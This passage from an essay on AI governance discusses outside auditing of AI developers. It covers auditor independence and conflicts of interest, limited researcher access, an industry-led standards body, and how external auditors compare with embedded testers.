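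Outside checks on AI developers are becoming more common, but the companies still control much of how these checks are set up. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. If each company can choose and replace its auditor, the auditor may have the same incentive to agree with its client that QinetiQ had on the Nimrod.

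OpenAI's chief executive promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot program appeared much more restrictive. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This body would be separate from each company but still part of the industry.

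In his three lines paper, Schuett treats outside audits as an addition to internal ones. Outside auditors may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and most audits cover only a single point in time. Resident assessors reduce these problems, but there are too few of them to follow every project.

The cases suggest using outsiders for questions in which everyone at a company has a stake, such as whether its most capable model is safe enough to release or who was at fault in a serious incident. Outsiders are a poor substitute for a tester who works with the team, because she can run the overnight test in the first week, before anyone outside knows there is a question to ask.
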